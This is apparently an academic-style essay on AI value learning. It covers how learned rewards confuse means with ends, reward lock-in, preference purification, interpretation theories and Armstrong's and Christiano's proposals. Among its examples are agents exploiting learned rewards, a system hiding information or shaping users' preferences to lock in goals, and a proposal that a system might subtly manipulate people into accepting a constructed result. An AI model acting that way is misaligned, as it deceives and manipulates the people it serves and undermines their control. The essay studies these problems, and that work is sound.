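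| Beach | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

An assistant that maximises the learned rewards will leave Emma on the coach, which is the worst thing it could do, even though the rewards look reasonable and the beach still has by far the highest. Leaving her on the coach earns 2.6 a day, while taking her to the beach earns (2.6 + 19.8)/17 = 1.3 a day.

With these numbers, the assistant goes wrong once β is above about 13%. If the beach were worth 1,000 and the daily chance of a trip were 1 in 1,000, it would go wrong with a β of just over 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible outcome if the final reward is large enough and the opportunity rare enough. Their proof requires the chance of the opportunity to be below β/3 and the reward to be above 9/β². For 1% conflation, that means a chance below 1 in 300 and a reward above 90,000, though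 much less extreme numbers can be enough, as in the example above.

Two features of the environment cause the failure. The agent can't visit the most rewarding state often, and it can spend as long as it likes in another state with a high value but a low reward. If Emma could stay at the beach, an assistant with the same faulty rewards would keep her there.

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that adding up instrumental value can count the same good more than once. The coach is valuable only because it leads to the beach, but the assistant receives part of that value again every day Emma stays on board. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the rewards it adds cancel out, so staying on board earns nothing extra.

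### How reward learning confuses means with ends

When developers train a reward function on people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, they usually assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. They would rather see a robot move towards a treasure than away from it, even if it doesn't reach the treasure in either clip.

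Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make a learner confuse value with reward completely. Suppose each clip shows a single step, both clips start in the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states. The starting state's reward then cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states where the clips end. With unlimited data, a learner that makes the usual assumption will mistake those values for rewards. It would give Emma's coach a reward of 16.8 and the beach 18.9, and leave her on the coach. The same would happen even if a day at the beach were worth only 1.1. The proof covers only single-step clips. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures with those too.

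In a 2018 experiment, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent went up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep collecting the reward there, whereas it could finish the level only once.

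The more serious examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from the transcripts might reward the short exercise for its own sake. Since a cured patient stops coming, the system could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A responsible company would notice and fix this, but the system might then start repeating a different step.

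Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for their three-state environment, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of *r* and *V*. Nobody has measured how often real applications have both features that make conflation so harmful. But many worthwhile things, such as recovering from an illness or getting a degree, happen rarely and follow a long series of unpleasant steps.

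### Learning rewards and expectations together

A learner can allow for people's expectations without assuming they are correct. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give each clip the score

total reward within the clip + *V*(final state)

where *V* is now whatever the person expects to follow, rightly or wrongly. The learner estimates both the rewards and *V* from the person's choices. It then discards *V* and plans with the rewards, using its own predictions of what will happen. If people really do ignore the future, the method still works, because *V* can be zero everywhere.

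Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two therefore made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. A rival model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. If that model assumes that people's beliefs are correct, it would infer a reward in the wrong place from the mistaken person's choices.

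On a grid of only 25 squares, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same square is more efficient, because *V* then cancels out. The simulated people also chose by exactly the rule the learner assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real people. In an environment like Emma's, removing most of the conflation may not be enough.

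### Ambitious and narrow value learning

A system might not need to infer a person's ultimate ends. In 2015, Christiano distinguished "ambitious" value learning, which means inferring what someone wants in the long run, from "narrow" value learning, which means inferring the subgoals and instrumental values behind what they are doing now.

The main argument for the ambitious approach is that a sufficiently capable system could make much better long-term plans than people can, including plans that nobody would have thought of. A person's current subgoals are little help in choosing the best of these plans. But the approach requires answers to questions about which people are uncertain or inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, or which creatures matter.

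The narrow approach is easier and closer to what developers already do. Where someone's preferences are unclear, the system only has to do as well as that person would and make changes they would reliably recognise as improvements. Christiano thought this approach would achieve more than it first appears to. People's instrumental goals include acquiring resources, staying in control of their AI systems and working out what they want. A system could pursue these with great ingenuity while leaving decisions about the distant future to its users. It could also help people think more carefully about their long-run values. People who get help with one short-term goal after another might carry out very sophisticated plans.

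In a discussion of this proposal, one reader pointed out that instrumental goals can stop making sense. People want dollars to buy things. A system that had learned how much someone values dollars, but not why, might sell their other possessions for dollars just as the currency collapsed. The reader compared this to learning a big multiplication table without knowing about multiplication. The table is simple if you know the rule, but otherwise you have to learn each entry separately and can't work out the next one.

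Another participant replied that a narrow learner could keep collecting data and know roughly what people's ends are (they don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering) without trying to maximise them. This seems a sensible compromise, but it requires even a narrow learner to have some knowledge of people's ends.

#### The assumed model picks the level

The same behaviour can fit goals at different levels, and Taylor pointed out that the assumed model of behaviour largely determines which level a system finds. Suppose a woman is filling in a job application. A system that models people as choosing subgoals that serve their utility function, then working on those subgoals, is more likely to infer that she wants the job. A system that models people as pursuing their utility function directly is more likely to infer that she wants to complete the form.

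Both explanations predict that she will fill in the next box, but they differ if the employer withdraws the vacancy, because someone who wants the job will stop. But she may want the job for the money, and the money to support her parents, so the observer needs a new test for each level, and some of those tests may never occur. Taylor also doubted that a system could find truly terminal goals this way, because the inferred utility function is stated in the person's current concepts, which they might revise on reflection.

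### Locking in today's goals

Next month the same woman may want to prepare for an interview, or she may have decided to change career. A system that learns her current subgoals has to update them as they change. Taylor noticed that this creates a conflict between the system's present and future versions. If the present version pursues only her current subgoals, it has an incentive to stop them from changing, because the future version would then work towards something else. For example, it might hide an advertisement for a course that would give her second thoughts about the job.

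Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this as "reward lock-in". In their example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but a system can show him some and turn him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. If the developers learn Bob's reward function while he is a conspiracy theorist and train the system to maximise it, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Retraining it on his latest preferences might not help, because Bob would say he wants more of the same.

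An alternative is to score each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, but this rewards the system for changing him. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the first one scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so converting him raises the total score if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these two, and found that each either risked influencing people in undesirable ways or was too cautious to be practical. In Bob's case, at least one version of him would consider any policy other than inaction worse than inaction.

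Personalised assistants make the problem more pressing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that they target a user's currently inferred preferences, and warns that systems strongly aligned with past preferences will become increasingly out of step as society changes.

#### A preference for autonomy

As an answer, Taylor proposed that people also have an instrumental preference for autonomy. For example, someone may study moral philosophy even though it could change their moral views, which looks bad by their current views. A system that learned this preference along with the others would avoid locking in someone's goals, because doing so would reduce their autonomy. But autonomy is a complicated concept and might be hard to learn, so Taylor wanted to build explicit models of it.

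Christiano replied that no special model was needed. People don't lock in their current subgoals, he argued, so any preferences that correctly explain their short-term behaviour must already imply that they wouldn't do so. The evidence is in the training data, and a system that missed it would also make bad predictions. He added that someone could take this as a reason to doubt value learning in general, but that autonomy was no different from any other preference.

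Taylor largely accepted this and came to see autonomy as one case of the broader problem of whether a system can apply abstract preferences in situations unlike its training data. Taylor was still concerned that a system designed to learn only fairly concrete preferences might be unable to represent a preference for autonomy at all.

Christiano's argument is convincing for the kinds of choices people already make. But people seldom have the power to lock in their own goals, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would object to the subtler methods an AI system might find. Some of the evidence even points the other way, since a dieter who avoids restaurants with desserts is deliberately restricting their own later choices. A system has to work out which restrictions people would welcome, and a model could get this wrong while predicting everyday behaviour very well.

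Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, look for a similar safeguard in the structure of instrumental goals. If someone cares only about baking a cake, they don't mind if the oven melts afterwards. But while they are still buying cocoa powder for the cake, they do care about the oven, because they need it. A chef baking one cake for a restaurant also has to leave clean plates and counter space for the other chefs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building AI systems that have only instrumental goals, and so avoid getting in the way of other goals.

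One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and saw no reason why such a system would respect people who want something else. Wentworth and Lorell hope that very different ends impose roughly the same constraints, but they have not yet stated those constraints precisely.

### Predicting values that a person has never shown

The links between means and ends can also help a system learn what people want. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight. He concluded this by assuming that the cousin values being healthy and uninjured and working out that a scorpion would threaten both, not by watching the cousin avoid scorpions. He argues that AI systems could solve the value generalization problem in the same way, by inferring values from other values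 as well as from behaviour.

His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

where *r*(*o*) is how good the outcome is in itself. The impact on another outcome *x* is the expected value of whether *x* happens if *o* occurs, minus the same expected value if *o* doesn't occur. All the probabilities are the person's own.

In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose, for illustration, that catching flu is worth −100 to her and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccine's impact is then −5 − (−15) = 10. If the injection is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 8. The system can now value something Miriam has never heard of. If she would believe that a painless nasal spray lowers her risk to 8%, the spray is worth −8 − (−15) = 7 to her. Standard IRL might simply assign a reward to being vaccinated, which wouldn't help value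 the spray. It would also conflate means with ends, because the vaccine's value comes from avoiding flu.

De Font-Reaulx is particularly hopeful that the method will work for unprecedented catastrophes, since almost any catastrophe would damage things people are known to care about. The method helps less with things people value for their own sake. His list of human values includes the preservation of the tiger, and if someone cares about tigers only for their own sake, a system can't derive this from their other values.

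#### When the person's beliefs are false

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it has a negligible effect on their health. Suppose smoking gives this person 5 units of pleasure and a serious illness is worth −100. They think smoking raises their risk of illness by 1 percentage point, but it raises it by 20. Smoking is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 by their own beliefs, and 5 − 20 = −15 by the facts. A system can use the first number to predict what they will do, but the second is a better guide to helping them. It can calculate the second only if it has kept the person's ends separate from their beliefs, which is a strong argument for de Font-Reaulx's approach. In this case, the system could also tell them the risk.

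The approach works less well if the system doesn't know that the belief is false and assumes that the smoker understands the risk. If smoking raises the risk of illness by 20 percentage points and gives 5 units of pleasure, it is worthwhile only if the illness is no worse than −25. The system would therefore conclude that the smoker cares about their health at most a quarter as much as they really do.

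The system would then apply this conclusion to everything connected with health. Suppose a screening test lowers the risk of serious illness by 4 percentage points, but is unpleasant enough to reduce its value by 2 units. The smoker values the lower risk at 4 units, so the test is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to them. The system would estimate the value of the lower risk at no more than 1 unit, so it would value the test at no more than 1 − 2 = −1 and advise against it. A single mistake about a belief can spread to many inferred values through the links the system uses to predict values it has not observed.

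The same links can help to reveal the mistake. If the smoker exercises, wears a seat belt and goes to the dentist, they probably do care about their health, so a false belief about smoking becomes more plausible. But addiction would explain the same pattern, and an addicted smoker needs help quitting more than they need information. Even if a false belief is the explanation, substituting the true probabilities assumes that learning the facts would change only the person's means. Sometimes it changes their ends as well.

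## Is there a definite thing a person wants, or must it be constructed?

If learning the facts would change someone's ends, a system could serve the ends they have now or the ones they would have afterwards. Choosing between these requires a standard for what counts as correct. The methods so far have mostly assumed that the person has a true reward function, and that an inferred one is wrong to the extent that it differs. But preferences might exist only as part of an interpretation of someone's behaviour, or people might partly create them by reflecting and choosing. These views imply different standards for when a preference specification is wrong.

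### Values as states of the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only behaviour, so people's preferences could still be recorded in their heads. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) suggests that the brain estimates the value of situations, including the rewards they lead to, and records it as feeling. On this account, human values are concepts that group together situations in which we have been rewarded, and the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to each concept encodes its value.

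Some evidence fits this. Someone who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any situation where a friend might suggest going to one. A reinforcement learner's estimates spread in the same way, from one state to the states that lead to it. The feelings also depend on the body's needs, as useful estimates should. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they are deprived of salt they start to want it, even if they have never tasted it while deprived.

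If Sotala is right, a specification of what a person wants can be inaccurate in the way a map can, and looking inside the brain could correct errors that can't be detected from behaviour. In one experiment, children pointed at one of two trays, knowing that they would get the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five treats and so got only two. An observer who assumed that they were rational would conclude that they wanted fewer treats, but their feelings about treats would presumably show that they wanted more.

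The brain contains more than one candidate for "what the person wants". Wanting and liking involve distinct neural processes, and researchers can suppress either without affecting the other. Sotala concentrates on liking, because behaviour we want but don't like seems closer to compulsion. He presents this as an intuition that needs more investigation. It is also a normative assumption, since a brain scan could measure both wanting and liking without establishing which one a helper should serve.

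Using the brain's value estimates also risks confusing means with ends, as in the case of Emma's coach. Sotala counts a value as intrinsic if it would keep its appeal after its link to the original reward was broken, and as instrumental if it would not.

Sotala acknowledges that the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to want the drug. The theory also may not give a single answer about what a person wants. When someone's intuitions conflict, they may think about each side in turn until one feels right, which can weaken the intuitions on the other side. If those intuitions also matter to another dilemma, the person's final values could depend on which dilemma they considered first.

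### Removing the mistakes

Behavioural economists often assume that people have consistent preferences but that their choices don't always reflect them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a method based on this assumption, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman named "preference purification". The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, then works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. For Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, this is what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

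The approach works well when people agree about the aim. For example, energy companies sometimes sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Few people would object to calling this a mistake.

Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a mathematical version in 2001, for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered survey questions about hypothetical treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, removes both distortions, as expected utility theory requires, and chooses a treatment using the corrected model. For the person who took a guaranteed 3 points because they treated an 80% chance of 4 as 60%, the corrected model would use 80% and favour the gamble.

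Inferring what a person wants is harder when nobody can say which choice is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then chose whether to sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but that doesn't establish which figure is wrong.

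B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more cautious method, which leaves some options unranked and so has fewer ways to be wrong. They discard choices made when people couldn't pay attention or process the information properly, and then rank two options only if the remaining choices between them don't depend on irrelevant circumstances. For the mug, this would mean that $2 is too little and $10 too much for the typical student, with no ranking of the mug against amounts in between.

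#### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Their test case is Joe, a cafeteria customer who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers.

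SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give. He still has to decide how to weigh health against pleasure, and neither economics nor the theory of rational choice gives a formula for that. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and if his reasons don't settle the question, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices can therefore depend on the display too, and if they do, they reveal no hidden preference.

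If we required a rational person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. We might have no way of knowing which ranking he would invent, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be identified with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, as some economists might suggest. They argue that System 2 probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences without them.

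The argument shows that removing mistakes may leave gaps in a person's preferences, and that anyone who uses purification needs some reason to think it won't. People may still have hidden preferences in some cases. Infante and colleagues also acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes are consistent with one another rather than how the person reasons. This makes the method more psychologically plausible, but consistency is a weak requirement. A student would be consistent whether they always valued the mug at $3.12 or always valued it at $7.12.

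*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies four principles behind economists' definitions of welfare. It finds that the main approaches differ in whether they rely on consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to people's own choices, or on the principle that what is good for someone shouldn't depend on context. These two principles conflict when Joe chooses different lunches depending on the display. Either the better lunch for him depends on the display, or someone has to overrule one of his choices.

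### Solving for Karl

In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the position of every particle and how he would move in any circumstances. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones; he wasn't proposing a practical method.

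His answer is that ordinary ideas about people supply the constraints. Lewis lists six, and two of them do most of the work for desires:

- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected utility of those available to him.
- **Charity.** Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place. More exactly, some shared set of basic values should produce approximately our desires when combined with our beliefs, and approximately Karl's when combined with his.

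The other four concern language, and connect what Karl says with what he believes.

These constraints exclude many of the strange explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. For example, saying that Karl wants to be ill but always acts against this goal violates both principles. Lewis thinks such principles are part of what we mean by "desire", so on his view this account of Karl misuses the word. Charity also helps with the smoker who underestimates the risk of illness. If the evidence he has seen would have misled us too, Charity is a reason to explain his smoking by a false belief rather than by an unusual indifference to his health.

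A specification can therefore be wrong because another fits the constraints better. But sometimes no interpretation fits them all, and different compromises give different answers. Lewis gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. Alice may be another, since Rationalization suggests that she prefers cake, but Charity suggests that she prefers fruit if we would want fruit in her place. Lewis doesn't say how much weight each principle should have.

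Lewis was much less willing to accept that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had missed a constraint. He called this his credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he also admits that the original problem was too individualistic, because what a person's states amount to depends partly on others of their kind.

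### No true preferences to check against

We can predict a chess program's moves from its circuits or its design, but it is usually easiest to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "taking the intentional stance". In his view, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

Some interpretations are still better than others. If a random number generator chose a man's every action, the log-probability reward would fit him perfectly but predict nothing beyond the frequencies the modeller started with. The intentional stance would therefore give no reason to say that he wants anything. The stance works very well for ordinary people, though two interpretations of the same person may work about equally well and still disagree in places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy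 of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a broader thesis that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner applies this view to value learning. In *The AI is the model*, he argues that an AI system needs a simplified model to represent the fact that "Charlie wants to go to the gym", because no particular arrangement of atoms is what Charlie wants. The model has to contain him as someone with desires, along with "going" and "gym". Many such models are possible, and Steiner denies that any one of them is the true one.

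He also doubts that a system could extract the values from this model and store them separately. A utility function over complete histories of the world would be too large to build or use. Any planner would have to keep querying the model of the person, so in practice the values would be spread throughout the system.

Steiner concludes that once we have chosen how to model people and how to learn their values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. This changes how we should understand Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what we care about when we optimise it. For example, a school can raise its test scores by teaching only the 100 questions on the test, without educating its students. Researchers often apply the law to AI by comparing a learned utility function with the person's true utility function, which doesn't exist on Steiner's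 view.

Steiner's view doesn't make every specification equally good, although one reader objected that it leaves no fact about whether an AI system is aligned with anyone, and therefore no problem to solve. In any reasonable model of the people involved, Joe wants to eat lunch and Karl doesn't want to be ill, so a specification that implies otherwise is wrong. Reasonable models differ on less familiar cases. This is worrying because a powerful optimiser looks for extreme outcomes, where the models are most likely to differ.

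*Goodhart*, the last post in Steiner's series on the subject, recommends choosing between models by learning how people want to be modelled. For instance, most people would want a system to treat what they say when drunk as less reliable. This gives people a say in how a system interprets them, but it is circular. A wish about how to be modelled is another preference, and the system needs a model to infer it. The system has to start with some model, and different starting models may lead to different results.

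In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano gave a related reason for suspecting that goal inference isn't a well-defined problem: there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of the person would do. SuperReasoner's lunch is a small example. The doubt is much more serious for decisions such as how to design a city, where a whole plan might depend on comparisons that nobody's preferences settle.

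### Preferences people make by reflecting

People do settle such questions for themselves, and sometimes change what they want in the process. The statistician Leonard Savage described doing this with the Allais paradox. The table shows four gambles, each decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
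| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage initially preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Then he noticed that the two gambles in each pair give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He had to change one of his preferences to satisfy his own theory of rational choice. He switched to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. But keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2 would have satisfied the theory equally well, so the theory did not determine which consistent preferences he should have.

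A defender of hidden preferences would say that Savage discovered what he had always wanted. But his preference may not have been settled until he made a decision.

#### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong accepts that somebody has to construct a person's preferences, and in 2019 he set out a programme for doing so. Its aim is to turn one person's preferences at one time into a utility function. The steps are roughly as follows:

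1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each is a comparison inside their mental model that varies one thing and keeps the rest fixed, such as being rich instead of poor. Each also has a weight, which measures its strength.
2. Work out what the concepts in these comparisons refer to, by finding which features of the world vary with them.
3. Fill in missing comparisons by predicting how the person would answer brief hypothetical questions. The questions must be short, because a long conversation could create preferences that weren't there before.
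4. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
5. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
6. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as wanting to be more generous.

The first step relies on Armstrong's normative assumption that what people's mental models label as better is what they prefer.

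The process also removes preferences that depend on factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the process keeps the wishes for happiness and respect but directs those wishes toward other things. It doesn't correct the person's morals, so a bigot's utility function will be bigoted unless the bigot's own meta-preferences count against the bigotry.

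#### One conflict, three answers

Suppose Farah has ten free hours a week, which she can spend helping an elderly neighbour or practising the guitar. Her partial preference for helping has a weight of 1, and her partial preference for practising has a weight of 3. She also wishes she were more generous, and this meta-preference doubles the weight of helping to 2.

The system has to extend these preferences to every possible division of her time. If each extra hour of an activity matters less than the one before, it might use the square root of the hours. With *h* as the number of hours spent helping, her utility before the adjustment is

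√*h* + 3√(10 − *h*)

which is highest when she helps for 1 hour. With the weight of helping doubled, it becomes

2√*h* + 3√(10 − *h*)

and the best plan is about 3.1 hours of helping.

If every hour matters equally, the utility after the adjustment is 2*h* + 3(10 − *h*), and Farah should spend all ten hours on the guitar. Her wish to be more generous then has no effect unless it raises the weight of helping to at least 3. Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from adding up preferences, but here that happens only if each extra hour on an activity counts for less than the one before.

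He also suggests protecting preferences about one's own identity more strongly, for example by combining them with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum. If Farah cares equally about being a good neighbour and being a guitarist, maximising the satisfaction of whichever preference is less satisfied would give each activity 5 hours.

The same feelings therefore lead to 0, 3.1 or 5 hours of helping, depending on choices the designer makes. Farah could presumably say which seems best, and her answer would be another partial preference to include. But she can't do this for every conflict, and she might answer differently if asked in a different way.

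#### Is the construction good enough?

Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much. He wants a result that is adequate and avoids disasters, even if it isn't unique. If someone has a strong preference against killing everyone, it goes into the sum and counts against any plan that would kill everyone. He estimated at least a 10% chance that the programme could lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

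One reader questioned the fourth step. He valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. He thought extending this preference to all possible worlds was a hard philosophical problem rather than a task for standard machine learning. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this, but placed the problem in the second step, finding what concepts refer to, where it remains just as hard.

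Another reader doubted that a utility function was the right form for the result. Some things people want from an AI system, such as willingness to accept correction, concern how it makes decisions. Translating them into preferences about the world takes several steps, and each could introduce errors. Armstrong wants a utility function for its stability. He expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future, and would rather choose a stable form deliberately than let an unstable one drift. But many people regard changing their values as part of growing up, and he acknowledges that his method doesn't easily accommodate this.

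People may also reject the result just because a machine has told them what they want. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing it, and said that if the result were fairly safe, we might want the system to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more, which seems right. Manipulation would also mean that their acceptance was no longer evidence that the result was good.

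A constructed specification can still be wrong if it rests on a false belief, omits a strong preference or breaks the rules of the construction. It can also follow the rules and produce a result the person would regard as a disaster. Armstrong allows for this by keeping some judgements outside the process as a final check. But if 3.1 hours and 5 hours both pass every check, no hidden fact about Farah makes one of them the right answer.

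### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function can misrepresent people even when it avoids disasters. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equal or ranked. But people sometimes face options that are good in such different ways that they seem neither equal nor ranked. In the paper's example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

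Improving one option slightly can help tell such a gap from indifference. Suppose Gita can't decide whether to stay or go, and the foreign employer raises its offer by $100 a year. If the options had been exactly equal, she should now prefer to go. If she still can't decide, a single number for each option can't describe her preferences, but a range can. Suppose staying is worth between 3 and 7 units to her, and leaving between 4 and 6. The raise moves the range for leaving to between 4.1 and 6.1. If she prefers one option only when its whole range is above the other's, she still has no preference.

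Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. Many of the methods covered so far assume that preferences are complete. For example, de Font-Reaulx's 2025 formula adds up an outcome's effects on everything a person cares about, which requires measuring all of it on a common scale.

A utility function also omits people's reasons. Two people may prefer the same film to another, one because it is funnier and the other because it is more beautiful. Predicting what each would think of a third film requires knowing their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness. They then weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose an option.

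The separate standards can be complicated. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply approximate versions of concepts like helpfulness, although they thought the models of 2024 were too poor at combining concepts to represent people on their own. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but even one that represents "freedom" and "security" perfectly still needs evidence of how Gita weighs them against each other, which she may not have decided.

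Gita can act without having a preference, for example by tossing a coin, and it would be a mistake to infer from the result that she values security more than freedom. Someone who defends utility functions could reply that she has to do something, so a complete ranking will emerge from what she does, but that ranking could include preferences she doesn't have. A specification can therefore be wrong by being too definite, even if it correctly predicts every choice.

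The gap may not last. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include acts of will, such as committing to a career, among people's reasons. Suppose Gita thinks for months, decides to leave and comes to see herself as someone who puts her family's security first. A perfect behaviour model might have predicted this a year earlier. But if her decision created the preference, a specification that ranked leaving first would have been wrong until she decided.

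## Can an AI act well without a finished specification of preferences?

An AI system could use a model of Gita's behaviour to help her without first extracting a complete set of preferences from it. It could predict what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time, and pursue that. It could do what she would do now, or what she would approve of. Or it could treat several rankings of her options as possible and ask her when the difference matters.

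### Predicting what the person would conclude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a goal by describing how to work out what is good. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a mathematical definition. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. In outline:

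1. Record what a person perceives and does.
2. Find *H*, the simplest program that produces the same actions from the same perceptions.
3. Place *H* in an imagined environment, *T*, with unlimited time and an unlimited computer.
4. Let *U* be the utility function that *H* eventually returns.

The AI system then takes the actions it expects to score highest on *U*. In an online discussion, *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano answered objections and explained that *H* would probably return a single number for the system to maximize, rather than a whole function. The modelled person could use the computer to simulate the AI system and base the number on the system's behaviour.

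Nobody could run this procedure, but the system only has to form beliefs about the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but we can use a theorem to estimate that roughly one number in 9 × 10²⁹ in that range is prime. Similarly, a system might be confident that *U* disfavours torture without knowing much else about it.

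With this approach, the modelled person can look for their own mistakes, so designers don't have to separate the person's aims from those mistakes. Designers also don't need a map between two sets of concepts. For example, Clara, who judged water by its taste, could learn about bacteria and then say what she wanted. The designers need only a prediction, but it is about someone in circumstances that no real person has experienced.

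#### Errors in the model

If a model predicts each of a person's decisions with 99.99% accuracy, it has a 37% chance of predicting 10,000 in a row correctly, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of predicting 100,000 in a row. Centuries of thought would involve far more than 100,000 decisions.

Christiano was sceptical of this kind of worry. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he argued that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly faulty simulation makes bad predictions and observations of the real person quickly rule it out. This is a good answer to faults that affect everyday behaviour, but it is less convincing for a fault that appears only after decades with an unlimited computer, because the record of the person's behaviour contains nothing similar.

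Designers also have to decide what to leave out of the model, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these decisions are ethical, even if they don't appear to be. For example, hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave out hunger. But someone who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for people who are.

#### A simplest model that isn't the person

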